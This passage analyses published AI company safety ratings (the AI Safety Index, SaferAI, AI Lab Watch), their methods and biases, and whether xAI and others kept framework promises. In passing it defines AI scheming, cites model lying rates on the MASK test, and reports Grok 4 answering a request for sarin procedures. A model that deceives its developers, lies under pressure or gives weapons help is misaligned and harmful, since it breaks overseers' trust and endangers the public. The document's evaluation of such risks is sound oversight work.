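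Letter grades are least informative at the bottom of the scale, because an F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. xAI and Mistral both have an F, but xAI's score is closer to Alibaba's, which is a D-, than to Mistral's. At least one reviewer must have graded Mistral above an F in one of the five domains where it received an F, because five zeros and a D- would average less than its overall score of 0.33.

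Letter grades hide some differences completely. The institute reports that OpenAI leads in risk assessment and Anthropic in existential safety, but both companies have a C+ in the first and a D+ in the second. The numerical scores are therefore better for comparing companies, though small gaps, such as Z.ai's lead of 0.01 points over Alibaba, deserve little weight.

### How much the framework counts

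Because the six domains count equally, a company's published framework makes up one sixth of its overall grade. If the panel had given Anthropic's framework an A+ instead of a B-, the company's score would have risen by at most 0.27, to 2.93, which is a B-. If Mistral published a framework as good as Anthropic's and changed nothing else, it would gain roughly 0.4 points and move from an F to a D-.

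Frameworks also have a small indirect effect on the overall grade, because one of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company signed the Seoul commitments and published the framework they require. But a reader who wants to know how good a company's framework is should look at the framework column, not the overall grade. xAI, for example, ranks seventh overall but fifth for its framework.

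Even that column measures more than the text of the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba have no published framework, yet each got a D-, one step below xAI, which has one. Reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and signing general safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic.

Anthropic's B- also combines two different judgements. The panel considered its framework the most detailed, and praised its outside reviews and its named officer for the policy. But one reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had damaged safety frameworks throughout the industry. Readers can't work out from the published grade how many points Anthropic lost for the retreat, as they could with SaferAI's weights.

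### One analyst's scorecard

Stein-Perlman used public information to give each company a percentage for each safety action on his list. He grouped the actions into categories and weighted both, partly by how important he thought they were for safety and partly by how much they reveal about a company. In *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025), he also announced a companion site on how well companies test their models for dangerous abilities.

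A copy of AI Lab Watch (2025) from July of that year has these results from the rebuilt scorecard:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
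| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Weighted score | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while it works around their safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman assessed whether companies had taken particular steps, and none of his seven categories is for the published framework as such. Many of the steps were preparations for models more capable than those of 2025, which is why so many scores are close to zero. Under extreme security, for instance, he assessed whether a company was preparing to protect its models from the world's best state-backed hackers.

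Unlike the Index, the scorecard lets readers calculate the total from its parts. Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment contributes about 12 points (0.27 × 44) and its 68% for safety research about 9.5, together more than three quarters of its 27% total. Readers who think published research should count for less can lower its weight and recalculate the total.

When Stein-Perlman announced the new version of the scorecard, he wrote that he didn't "feel great" about the numbers and saw it mostly as a collection of information. On the site, he called the scores and weights largely judgement calls and said he stood behind the words more than the numbers.

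Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He argued that they conveyed real information that a more cautious design would lose, and said he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

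Another commenter, Anders Lindström, wanted the percentages removed because he thought they rested on guesswork. He asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the discussion answered him. SaferAI could at least point to its list of seven marks in response. Stein-Perlman's reply works if the number is there to guide readers to the text, since they can see from a 3% next to a 44% where a company has done little. But it is a poor defence of the totals, because people can quote them without reading the text.

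### Seven reviewers or one

A panel protects a rating from one person's mistakes and blind spots. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers include machine learning professors and governance specialists, and no individual could know all six domains equally well. But reviewers may apply different standards, and the institute acknowledges a tension between letting them weigh the indicators as they see fit and keeping the grades consistent.

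The reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies when there was no evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the lack of reports that these companies had punished whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. Alibaba got a D- despite a documented case of retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. It may have earned that grade on other indicators, but readers can't check this from the published grades.

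With so few reviewers, one reviewer can also change a company's overall letter grade. If all seven graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI's grade by a full letter, the domain score would rise by 0.14 and the overall score by 0.024, about enough to turn OpenAI's C into a C+. If only four had graded the domain, the overall score would rise by 0.04. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

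A single analyst is more likely to apply the same standard to every company. An analyst can also explain each score, which is hard for a panel that only averages its members' letter grades. But an analyst can publish without anyone else's agreement, and any mistake about what matters affects the whole scorecard.

The two raters also treated undisclosed information differently. Companies rarely disclose how they protect their model weights, so the institute left this out of the Index, even though it considers such protection critical. Stein-Perlman scored security and gave every company between 0% and 5%. Including security shows readers that it matters, but may lower a company's score for secrecy that is itself good security practice. Leaving it out avoids that unfairness, but then a company with badly protected weights loses no points.

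When six domains are averaged into one grade, a company can make up for a weakness in one with strength in another that has little to do with it. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing offsets its D+ for existential safety, although openness about a model doesn't help anyone control it. The largest gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is in governance, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. A regulator interested in dangerous capabilities would learn more from the risk assessment column, where the two companies have the same grade. AI Lab Watch covered only extreme risks, so its total is easier to interpret.

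An institution's clearest advantage is that it can keep the work going. The Summer 2026 Index is the fourth edition, and it has staff to gather evidence and send out surveys. AI Lab Watch depended on one person's time. According to Stein-Perlman's list of posts, its blog had no new posts from early November 2024 to mid-April 2025, and he gave up the site five months later.

The Future of Life Institute still uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research as evidence for the existential safety grades in its Index, and its staff have added newer papers and the companies AI Lab Watch didn't cover. The institute also uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for the framework domain, but its own panel does the scoring. So the raters are not fully independent. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in a framework, the institute's reviewers could miss it too.

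### The raters' own positions

Both raters want AI companies to change. Stein-Perlman wrote on his front page that he worries about powerful AI causing an existential catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute goes further and campaigns for AI regulation in the United States, launching a multimillion-dollar campaign in February 2026, according to the news list on its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*.

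Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several panel members share the Future of Life Institute's concerns, naming Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. On the institute's page for the Index, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous".

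To limit bias, the institute leaves the grading to unpaid outsiders, selected for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It says its staff used the same search methods for every company, and it publishes the grading sheets so that others can check the evidence. These measures help guard against financial bias and careless research. They do less to prevent bias from shared opinions, since a strong view about AI risk isn't usually considered a conflict of interest. The institute also still chooses the indicators, evidence and reviewers, and it concedes that panellists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

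One way to test the effect is to drop existential safety, the domain where the panel's views should matter most. Averaging the letter grades in the other five domains gives Anthropic 2.80, OpenAI 2.26, Google DeepMind 2.14, Meta 1.26, Alibaba 0.82, Z.ai 0.68, xAI 0.54, DeepSeek 0.28 and Mistral 0.14. Only Alibaba and Z.ai change places, and they were practically tied already. A reader who thinks fears of losing control of AI are exaggerated would therefore rank the companies in almost the same order.

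AI Lab Watch's ranking passes a similar test. Removing scheming, the most speculative of its large categories, raises Anthropic's score to about 34%, Google DeepMind's to 24% and OpenAI's to 21%, but doesn't change their order.

Neither test can detect a panel or an analyst who is too harsh on everyone. Such harshness would lower all the grades without changing the ranking, so the order of the companies is more trustworthy than the claim that the best of them deserves only a C+. The institute could publish the individual grades without the reviewers' names, so that readers could see how widely they differed and whether a few very low marks had pulled down the averages.

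The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, one of the graded companies, was an early supporter of the institute. If this has affected the grades, it hasn't done so in xAI's favour.

#### Two indicators about the institute's own causes

One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company can therefore gain or lose credit based on how it treats the rater and whether it supports a particular policy, neither of which directly makes a model safer.

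The institute justifies giving credit for answering its survey by pointing to gaps in public information. Those gaps are a reason to send a survey, but they don't explain why answering should earn separate credit, since useful answers already count as evidence in other domains. The institute also gives credit for signing a call for a ban, and argues that a signature publicly commits a company to restraint. That is a reason for credit only if a ban is the right policy, which many people who worry about AI risk would dispute.

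The letter seems to have made little difference to the grades. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, but only a few employees did at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Z.ai still got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba and xAI, where nobody signed, while Anthropic got a B+.

The survey could matter more. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, each would make up one sixtieth of the overall grade, and the best mark on one would add about 0.07 points more than the worst. xAI, which had answered the survey for earlier editions, is 0.05 points short of a D-, so full credit for answering could have raised its grade from an F to a D-. But reviewers can give the survey indicator no weight, and nobody outside the panel knows whether they did.

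The answers themselves probably have a larger effect. The five companies that responded hold the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to reply, but replies also give reviewers information they can credit. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, have not published a whistleblowing policy, and some of what reviewers know about their rules comes from the survey. Not responding may therefore partly explain a company's low grade.

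#### Mistral's objection

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so businesses that use the models decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe is itself a danger.

The objection is partly valid. One indicator is whether a developer prevents customers from removing safety features through fine-tuning, and a company can hardly do that once anyone can download and retrain the model. But this is one of nine indicators in one domain, and Mistral failed five domains. Z.ai also releases open-weight models, and it got a C- for current harms, where Mistral got an F. Publishing weights also doesn't stop a company from writing a safety framework, adopting a whistleblowing policy or testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Testing arguably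 matters more for an open model, because the developer can't recall it.

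## Comparing scores between raters and between editions

A company's score can change between editions because the company did something different or because the rater changed what it measures. Two raters can also score the same company differently because they measure different things.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

Five companies appear in all three main ratings from 2025.

| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index, July 2025 |
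|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | 2.10 |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | 1.06 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 1.76 |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | 1.23 |

The scales differ, so it is safer to compare the order of the companies in each column than the percentages. Anthropic comes first in all three, but the raters disagree sharply about Meta. SaferAI puts it a point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score. (Stelling and colleagues cite 20% for Google DeepMind, a point less than in the July 2025 copy of the site.)

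In AI Lab Watch's ratings, most of Google DeepMind's 16.4-point lead over Meta comes from two of the seven categories. Google DeepMind scored 29% for risk assessment, which has a weight of 27%, and Meta scored 1%, a difference worth 7.6 points. Google DeepMind's higher score for safety research, 56% against 28%, adds another 3.9 points. SaferAI ignores the tests a company has run and the papers it has published unless the company's framework commits it to continuing that work.

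On the criteria SaferAI counts, Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point overall, which is too little to call its framework better. Meta is ahead by six points in risk analysis, four in governance and one in risk identification, but trails by seven in risk treatment. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with committing more explicitly to modelling risks and to monitoring its systems after release, and they criticise Google DeepMind for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The two companies had promised about the same amount, but AI Lab Watch judged that Google DeepMind had done far more.

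Stelling and colleagues argue that the ratings "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different things. This is persuasive for AI Lab Watch but less so for the AI Safety Index, which grades frameworks separately using SaferAI's criteria. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+. According to the institute's summary, Meta had set the trigger for its safeguards too high and hadn't made clear who makes decisions. SaferAI's scorers also mark a company down for unclear authority, but not for setting a threshold too high. So part of the raters' disagreement is about the quality of Meta's framework, and the panel's grades are more useful to a reader who cares where the thresholds are. By July 2026 the gap in the panel's grades had narrowed to a C against a C-.

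### What agreement between raters shows

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published ratings on 17 July 2025. The institute's Index takes its criteria for frameworks from SaferAI, and some of its evidence from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. Both rank Anthropic's framework first, but because of this overlap, the Index's ranking adds little evidence beyond SaferAI's score. Journalists nonetheless treated the ratings as two separate findings, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that the two analyses aligned.

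Two domains, safety frameworks and existential safety, use material borrowed from other raters. The Summer 2026 letter grades in the other four domains average 2.83 for Anthropic, 2.25 for OpenAI, 2.18 for Google DeepMind and 1.15 for Meta, and no other company averages above 0.85. The top four stay in the same order without the two domains, so the panel's ranking of the leaders doesn't depend on the other raters' work.

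Even so, all three raters rely mostly on what companies publish, so a company that releases detailed system cards gives each of them more to credit. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. If a company exaggerated how well it had tested a model, all the raters could repeat the error. When raters share evidence, their disagreement is more informative than their agreement, because it must come from how they judged the evidence.

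### SaferAI's change of method

SaferAI published its first rating in October 2024 and scored six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. According to TIME, Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and it gave xAI 0. In July 2025 SaferAI switched to percentages, and no company did better than "weak".

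| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% | -9 |
| Google DeepMind | about 28% | 20% | about -8 |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | +8 |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | +18 |

Anthropic's 44% is 2.2 divided by 5. TIME gives the earlier scores for Meta and xAI as percentages. The estimate for Google DeepMind is based on Semafor's report that the company had twice Meta's score in 2024. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the second edition, with 33%.

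Semafor also incorrectly wrote that SaferAI "ran the same analysis" both times. In the second edition, SaferAI stopped counting documents other than the framework, added governance as a fourth dimension, and scored companies against 65 detailed criteria. SaferAI told TIME that the more detailed method accounted for some of the differences.

The gains by Meta and xAI, which both published their first frameworks in 2025, are probably real. Counting fewer documents can only lower a company's score, yet both scored higher on the framework alone than they had on everything they'd published. Adding governance didn't raise their averages either, because in the later paper Meta's governance score is below its average for the other three dimensions and xAI's is the same as its average. The new criteria may have been more generous in places, but they can hardly explain an 18-point rise from zero. The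 improvement was in the written record, though, and the scores can't show whether either company's practice also improved.

Anthropic's fall is harder to explain. Adding governance, its best dimension, raised its total. On the other three, it averages about 29% in the later paper, 15 points below its 2024 score. The new method probably explains part of this drop, because Anthropic no longer gets credit for research outside its framework and has to meet more detailed criteria. But Anthropic had also rewritten its policy in October 2024, just after SaferAI's first rating. In May 2025, days before it released its Claude 4 models, it removed a commitment to protect models of that level against insider threats. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, called this "very bad process".

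The change on insider threats can account for only a small part of the fall in Anthropic's score. An average criterion in risk treatment is worth about 1.2 points, so going from full marks to zero on three such criteria would have lost Anthropic only about 3.6 points. Someone would have to score Anthropic's old policy on the 65 criteria to tell how much of the rest came from the October rewrite and how much from the new method.

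Most of Google DeepMind's fall probably comes from changes in the method. The new dimension, governance, is the company's worst. Without it the company would average 23%, so adding it explains about three of the eight points. Losing credit for research may explain much of the rest. Campos told TIME that the company scored low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contain few solid commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson objected that the ratings left out some of its safety work, and SaferAI's second edition does so by design. Campos also criticised the company for releasing Gemini 2.5 without safety information, but that can't have lowered the score, which covers only the framework.

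Scores can also move slightly when a company has changed nothing. Anthropic went from 35% in July 2025 to 34% in the later paper, although SaferAI was scoring the May 2025 policy both times. Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed over time, but the wording of some criteria changed between the two assessments, so a difference of a point or two is not worth interpreting. The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's most recent update to July 2026, and comparing those scores with the 2025 ones first requires checking whether the criteria have changed again.

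### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has kept its six domains and letter grading since the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (11 December 2024), but the indicators, companies and reviewers have changed with each new edition.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 34 | 35 | 37 |
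| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
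| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

All thirty grades fit the rule that a company has to reach a letter's full value to get it.

The method changed most between the first two editions. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) had eight fewer indicators than its predecessor. Two reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, had left the panel and one had joined. Scores rose for five of the six companies in both editions, and the median gain was about 0.45. Because the method changed at the same time, it is hard to attribute any one company's gain to better safety practice.

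A developer's rank can also fall while its score rises. The institute's July 2025 press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), led with Google DeepMind's loss of second place. But Google DeepMind's score had risen from 1.55 to 1.76 and its grade from D+ to C-. It fell to third only because OpenAI's score rose by 0.78.

For its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute dropped two of the 34 indicators because they were based on one-off robustness tests that it couldn't repeat on newer models, and added three on voluntary commitments. It also gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for the first time, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined the panel. Z.ai and DeepSeek then made the largest gains, of 0.50 and 0.65. The institute praised some of what these companies had done, such as Z.ai's decision to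 let outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, but reviewers may also have started to give credit for what Chinese law requires. This can't fully explain the changes in the companies' scores, because reviewers still had the summary in July 2026, when DeepSeek lost most of its gain and Z.ai lost about half.

The July 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators and added two. Of the eight companies in both editions, seven scored lower and only Meta scored higher. Axios reported that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Ranks exaggerate changes in this part of the table, because only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in December 2025. Meta gained 0.22 points, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because the companies near it had all fallen below 0.9.

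Two raters can report opposite trends for the same company. SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's score from about 28% in October 2024 to 20% in July 2025, while the Index raised its grade for the company's framework from D- in December 2024 to C+ a year later. Google DeepMind may have improved its framework in the second half of 2025, but much of the contradiction probably arises because SaferAI's earlier score also covered documents other than the framework.

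### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

OpenAI has a C with a downward arrow in the Summer 2026 table, after a C+ in December 2025. The report's text has a C+ instead, which is probably a mistake, since the institute's web page for the Index also has a C.

OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C because a C+ starts at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, more than twice as much, but it kept its C and has no arrow. The two companies now have the same grade even though their scores are 0.27 apart, nine times the size of OpenAI's fall.

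A change in the panel could produce a drop of 0.03 even if no reviewer changed their mind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel between the two editions, and Robert Trager joined. Suppose for simplicity that every reviewer grades every domain, and that in December the two who left gave OpenAI an average of 2.40 while the other six gave it 2.28. The panel's average would be (2 × 2.40 + 6 × 2.28) / 8 = 2.31. If those six gave the same grades in July and the newcomer matched their average, OpenAI would get 2.28. Outsiders can't check whether this happened, but reviewers could easily differ by 0.12, which is less than half the distance between a C and a C+.

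The domain grades moved further, but the changes largely cancelled out. OpenAI rose by one step in current harms and in existential safety, fell by one step in governance and in information sharing, and kept its C+ for its framework. Its largest change was a drop from a B to a C+ in risk assessment. Anthropic's grade there fell by the same amount, and OpenAI overtook it to lead the domain, so a cause that affected both companies is more likely than a decline in OpenAI's testing. One possible cause is that reviewers objected to the lack of human uplift trials for any of the flagship models, although Anthropic had already skipped such a trial in the December edition.

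The fall from C+ to C is therefore almost no evidence of a change at OpenAI. The median company lost 0.09 points between the editions, so OpenAI did slightly better than most. Its gain of 0.78 points in July 2025 was about a third of a point more than the median gain, so it is much more likely to reflect something the company did, but the change in method makes the size of the improvement uncertain.

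### Checking a reported rise or fall

A reader can check a reported change in five steps. xAI's fall from a D to an F in July 2026 is a useful example because it is too large to dismiss as noise.

1. Find the scores behind the letters and ranks. xAI went from 1.17 to 0.65, a loss of 0.52. As a rough guide, ignore changes of less than about 0.1 in the Index or two points at SaferAI. If two of eight reviewers grade a company half a letter higher than the rest, their departure alone lowers its score by a little over 0.1.

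2. List what the rater changed, including the scale, the evidence, the criteria, the weights and the reviewers. If possible, compare only the parts that both editions scored. The two new indicators in July 2026 were in current harms, where xAI already had an F, so they can't have cost it much. The departing reviewers would have had to grade xAI about two full letters above their colleagues to explain the loss.

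3. Compare the change with what happened to other companies. The median company lost 0.09, so xAI did about 0.43 worse than that.

4. Find the domains or criteria that moved, and look for a document, test or event that could explain them. xAI lost a full letter in both governance and information sharing, and one step each in risk assessment and safety frameworks.

5. Ask whether the company changed what it does or only what it discloses. Only two companies changed whether they answered the institute's survey between these editions. xAI stopped and its score fell, while Meta started and its score rose. Some of xAI's fall may therefore come from reviewers knowing less about the company, particularly about its whistleblowing rules.

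## Checking whether the graded promises were kept

A framework score measures what a company says it will do. Stelling and colleagues accept that the score can therefore be too low for a company that manages its risks well but writes little about them, and too high for one that makes detailed promises and then ignores them. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which companies' scores are misleading.

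Stelling and colleagues defend the low scores by explaining that they chose practices they think companies should describe in public, so they count thin documentation as a failing even if the practice itself is sound. That is reasonable for a regulator, who can't enforce what a company hasn't written down, but less helpful to someone who wants to know which company is least likely to cause a disaster. No similar defence exists for giving marks to promises that a company breaks, though readers can catch some broken promises by checking them one at a time.

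### Grok 4

To check a promise, a reviewer starts with its exact wording in the version that applied when the model came out, including whether the company wrote "will" or "may" and which models the promise covered. The reviewer then finds a release that fell under the promise, reads its system card and records what is missing. The reviewer may conclude that the company kept the promise, kept it late or broke it. Often the reviewer can't tell, because a company that doesn't report a test may have skipped it or may have run it without publishing the results.

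Stelling and colleagues use xAI's Grok 4 as their example of poor follow-through, because xAI released the model without a system card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. But xAI could have met that commitment with a private briefing for regulators. In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (February 2025), the company wrote that it "may publish" several kinds of information, including benchmark results, which it would "share with relevant audiences" when it released a major model. The draft also applied only to models "not currently in development", and xAI didn't say which models it was already developing.

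xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to the model's entry in Microsoft's online catalogue, *Grok 4* (2025). Eight days later, xAI had still not published a card for it, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results. Nolan pointed out that xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include disclosing what a model can do and being open about its risk assessment. Those commitments are a better basis than the draft for the complaint about the missing card.

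xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. Its results can be set against the example limits from the February draft.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory skills | 15% | 60% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in biology protocols | 20% | 47% |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biological knowledge | 65% | 87% |
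| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 30% | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous knowledge of cyberattacks | 50% | 79% |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing biology protocols | 50% | Not reported |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 50% | 43% |

Grok 4 exceeded all five of the limits on dangerous knowledge and skills for which xAI reported a result. This doesn't prove that xAI broke a promise, because it had called those limits examples and left the real ones for a later version. Its final framework, published on the same day as Grok 4's model card, omits most of the example limits. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also notes that it is unclear whether the limits were for a model with its safeguards on. xAI ran these tests with the safeguards off. It acknowledges that Grok 4 has strong biological abilities and says it added filters to block help with weapons.

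The draft's firmest promise on testing got less attention. xAI wrote that internal and qualified external red teams "will" attack the model's safeguards. In the card, xAI reports the model's resistance to standard jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), but it doesn't mention any outside team attacking the safeguards. It also reports that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the harmful requests in its own test set. But in the week after the card came out, AI Lab Watch found that the model still complied with a direct request for procedures to make the nerve agent sarin, though it later stopped doing so. This was one analyst trying one prompt, but an external red team would probably have tried something similar before the release.

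The record for Grok 4 is therefore mixed. xAI published its results, but late, and it took six months to update the draft instead of the planned three. It is impossible to tell whether an outside red team ever attacked the safeguards.

Anyone who does this kind of check should save dated copies of the documents, because a developer can edit a document without changing its date. The first version of the Grok 4 card named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI removed the institute's name on 21 or 22 August and left the card's date unchanged. xAI also deleted a paragraph reporting the institute's finding that Grok 4 without safeguards, like other leading models, posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon.

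### A limit that xAI broke within a week

Precise promises are much easier to check. The final version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August, requires a model to lie less than half the time on MASK before it is deployed. MASK compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a lying rate of 71.9%.

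xAI released the model anyway. It argued that the result was not a serious concern because the model was for programming and few people would use it as a general assistant. That may be true, but the sentence that sets the limit has no exception for programming models. In a coda to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman observed that xAI never directly acknowledged violating its framework.

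A breach like this can't lower a company's score under SaferAI's method, which grades whether the company has stated a measurable limit but not whether it has kept to it. A rater could correct for this by publishing, next to each score, a list of the promises it checked, with the verdict and evidence for each.

xAI has since become easier to check in some ways. On its page *Trust & Safety*, it says that it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models, without the earlier "may". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, includes a changelog. Five days after that date, xAI listed corrections to its results on four tests, one of them MASK, so a reader who had used the original figures would have had to redo the check. But some of the new promises are ones that outsiders can't verify. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company says it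 will carry out a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. Unless it publishes each assessment, only someone with access to the company could confirm that it took place.

A check can also show that a worrying practice broke no promise. For example, OpenAI's staff used a new model widely before outsiders had finished testing it. Version 2 of the company's framework requires safeguards against misuse at that stage only for a Critical model, so this use was consistent with the framework unless the model was Critical. A reviewer may still mark OpenAI down for having a weak rule.

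### Sixteen companies and the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether sixteen companies had kept eight commitments to the Biden administration. Fifteen of the companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple made them in 2024. The commitments included testing models with red teams, protecting model weights and reporting safety evaluations.

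The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each. A company got a 1 only if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024 that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. They disagreed on the rest, even with a yes-or-no scale, mostly because the commitments were so vague, and the whole team settled those scores.

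The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. All sixteen had reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they share information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

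Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their other results. With three indicators, the sixteen companies could earn 48 points in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had the highest score, two points each, which leaves Amazon and Google with one each. The total is 8 out of 48, or 17%.

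These scores show what companies disclosed, which isn't always what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored zero on them.

Other scores are too generous. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the sixteen don't make models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it.

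Eight companies appear in both this study and SaferAI's rating, and they rank in nearly the same order. The main exception is Meta, which ranks higher for its framework than for keeping its White House commitments. The similar order might mean that companies with better frameworks also keep more of their promises, but it could also arise because both assessments give companies credit for publishing detailed documents.

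The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were already doing more of what the commitments covered. Measuring an effect would have required knowing what each company was doing before it signed.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are limited, partly because most frameworks are recent and companies publish little. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute said that companies' safety practices "fall short of public commitments", but its announcement compares companies with emerging global standards and doesn't check their promises one by one.

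### Whether test results support the safety claims

A company can run and publish every test it promised and still draw the wrong conclusion from the results. In 2025 Stein-Perlman announced a site to examine this, AI Safety Claims Analysis (AISafetyClaims.org), in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. He checked whether the published results supported the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models weren't too dangerous.

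AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* concluded that the companies' published test results mostly didn't back up what they said about their models' capabilities. OpenAI said that its o3 model was close to being able to help novices create biological threats but couldn't yet do so. But on three of the four biology tests it reported, its models matched or clearly beat human experts, and on the fourth o3 nearly reached the highest score the test could usefully measure. OpenAI didn't say what score would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently help with the hardest steps in making a weapon, but it published only six multiple-choice tests and didn't compare the results with what people can do.

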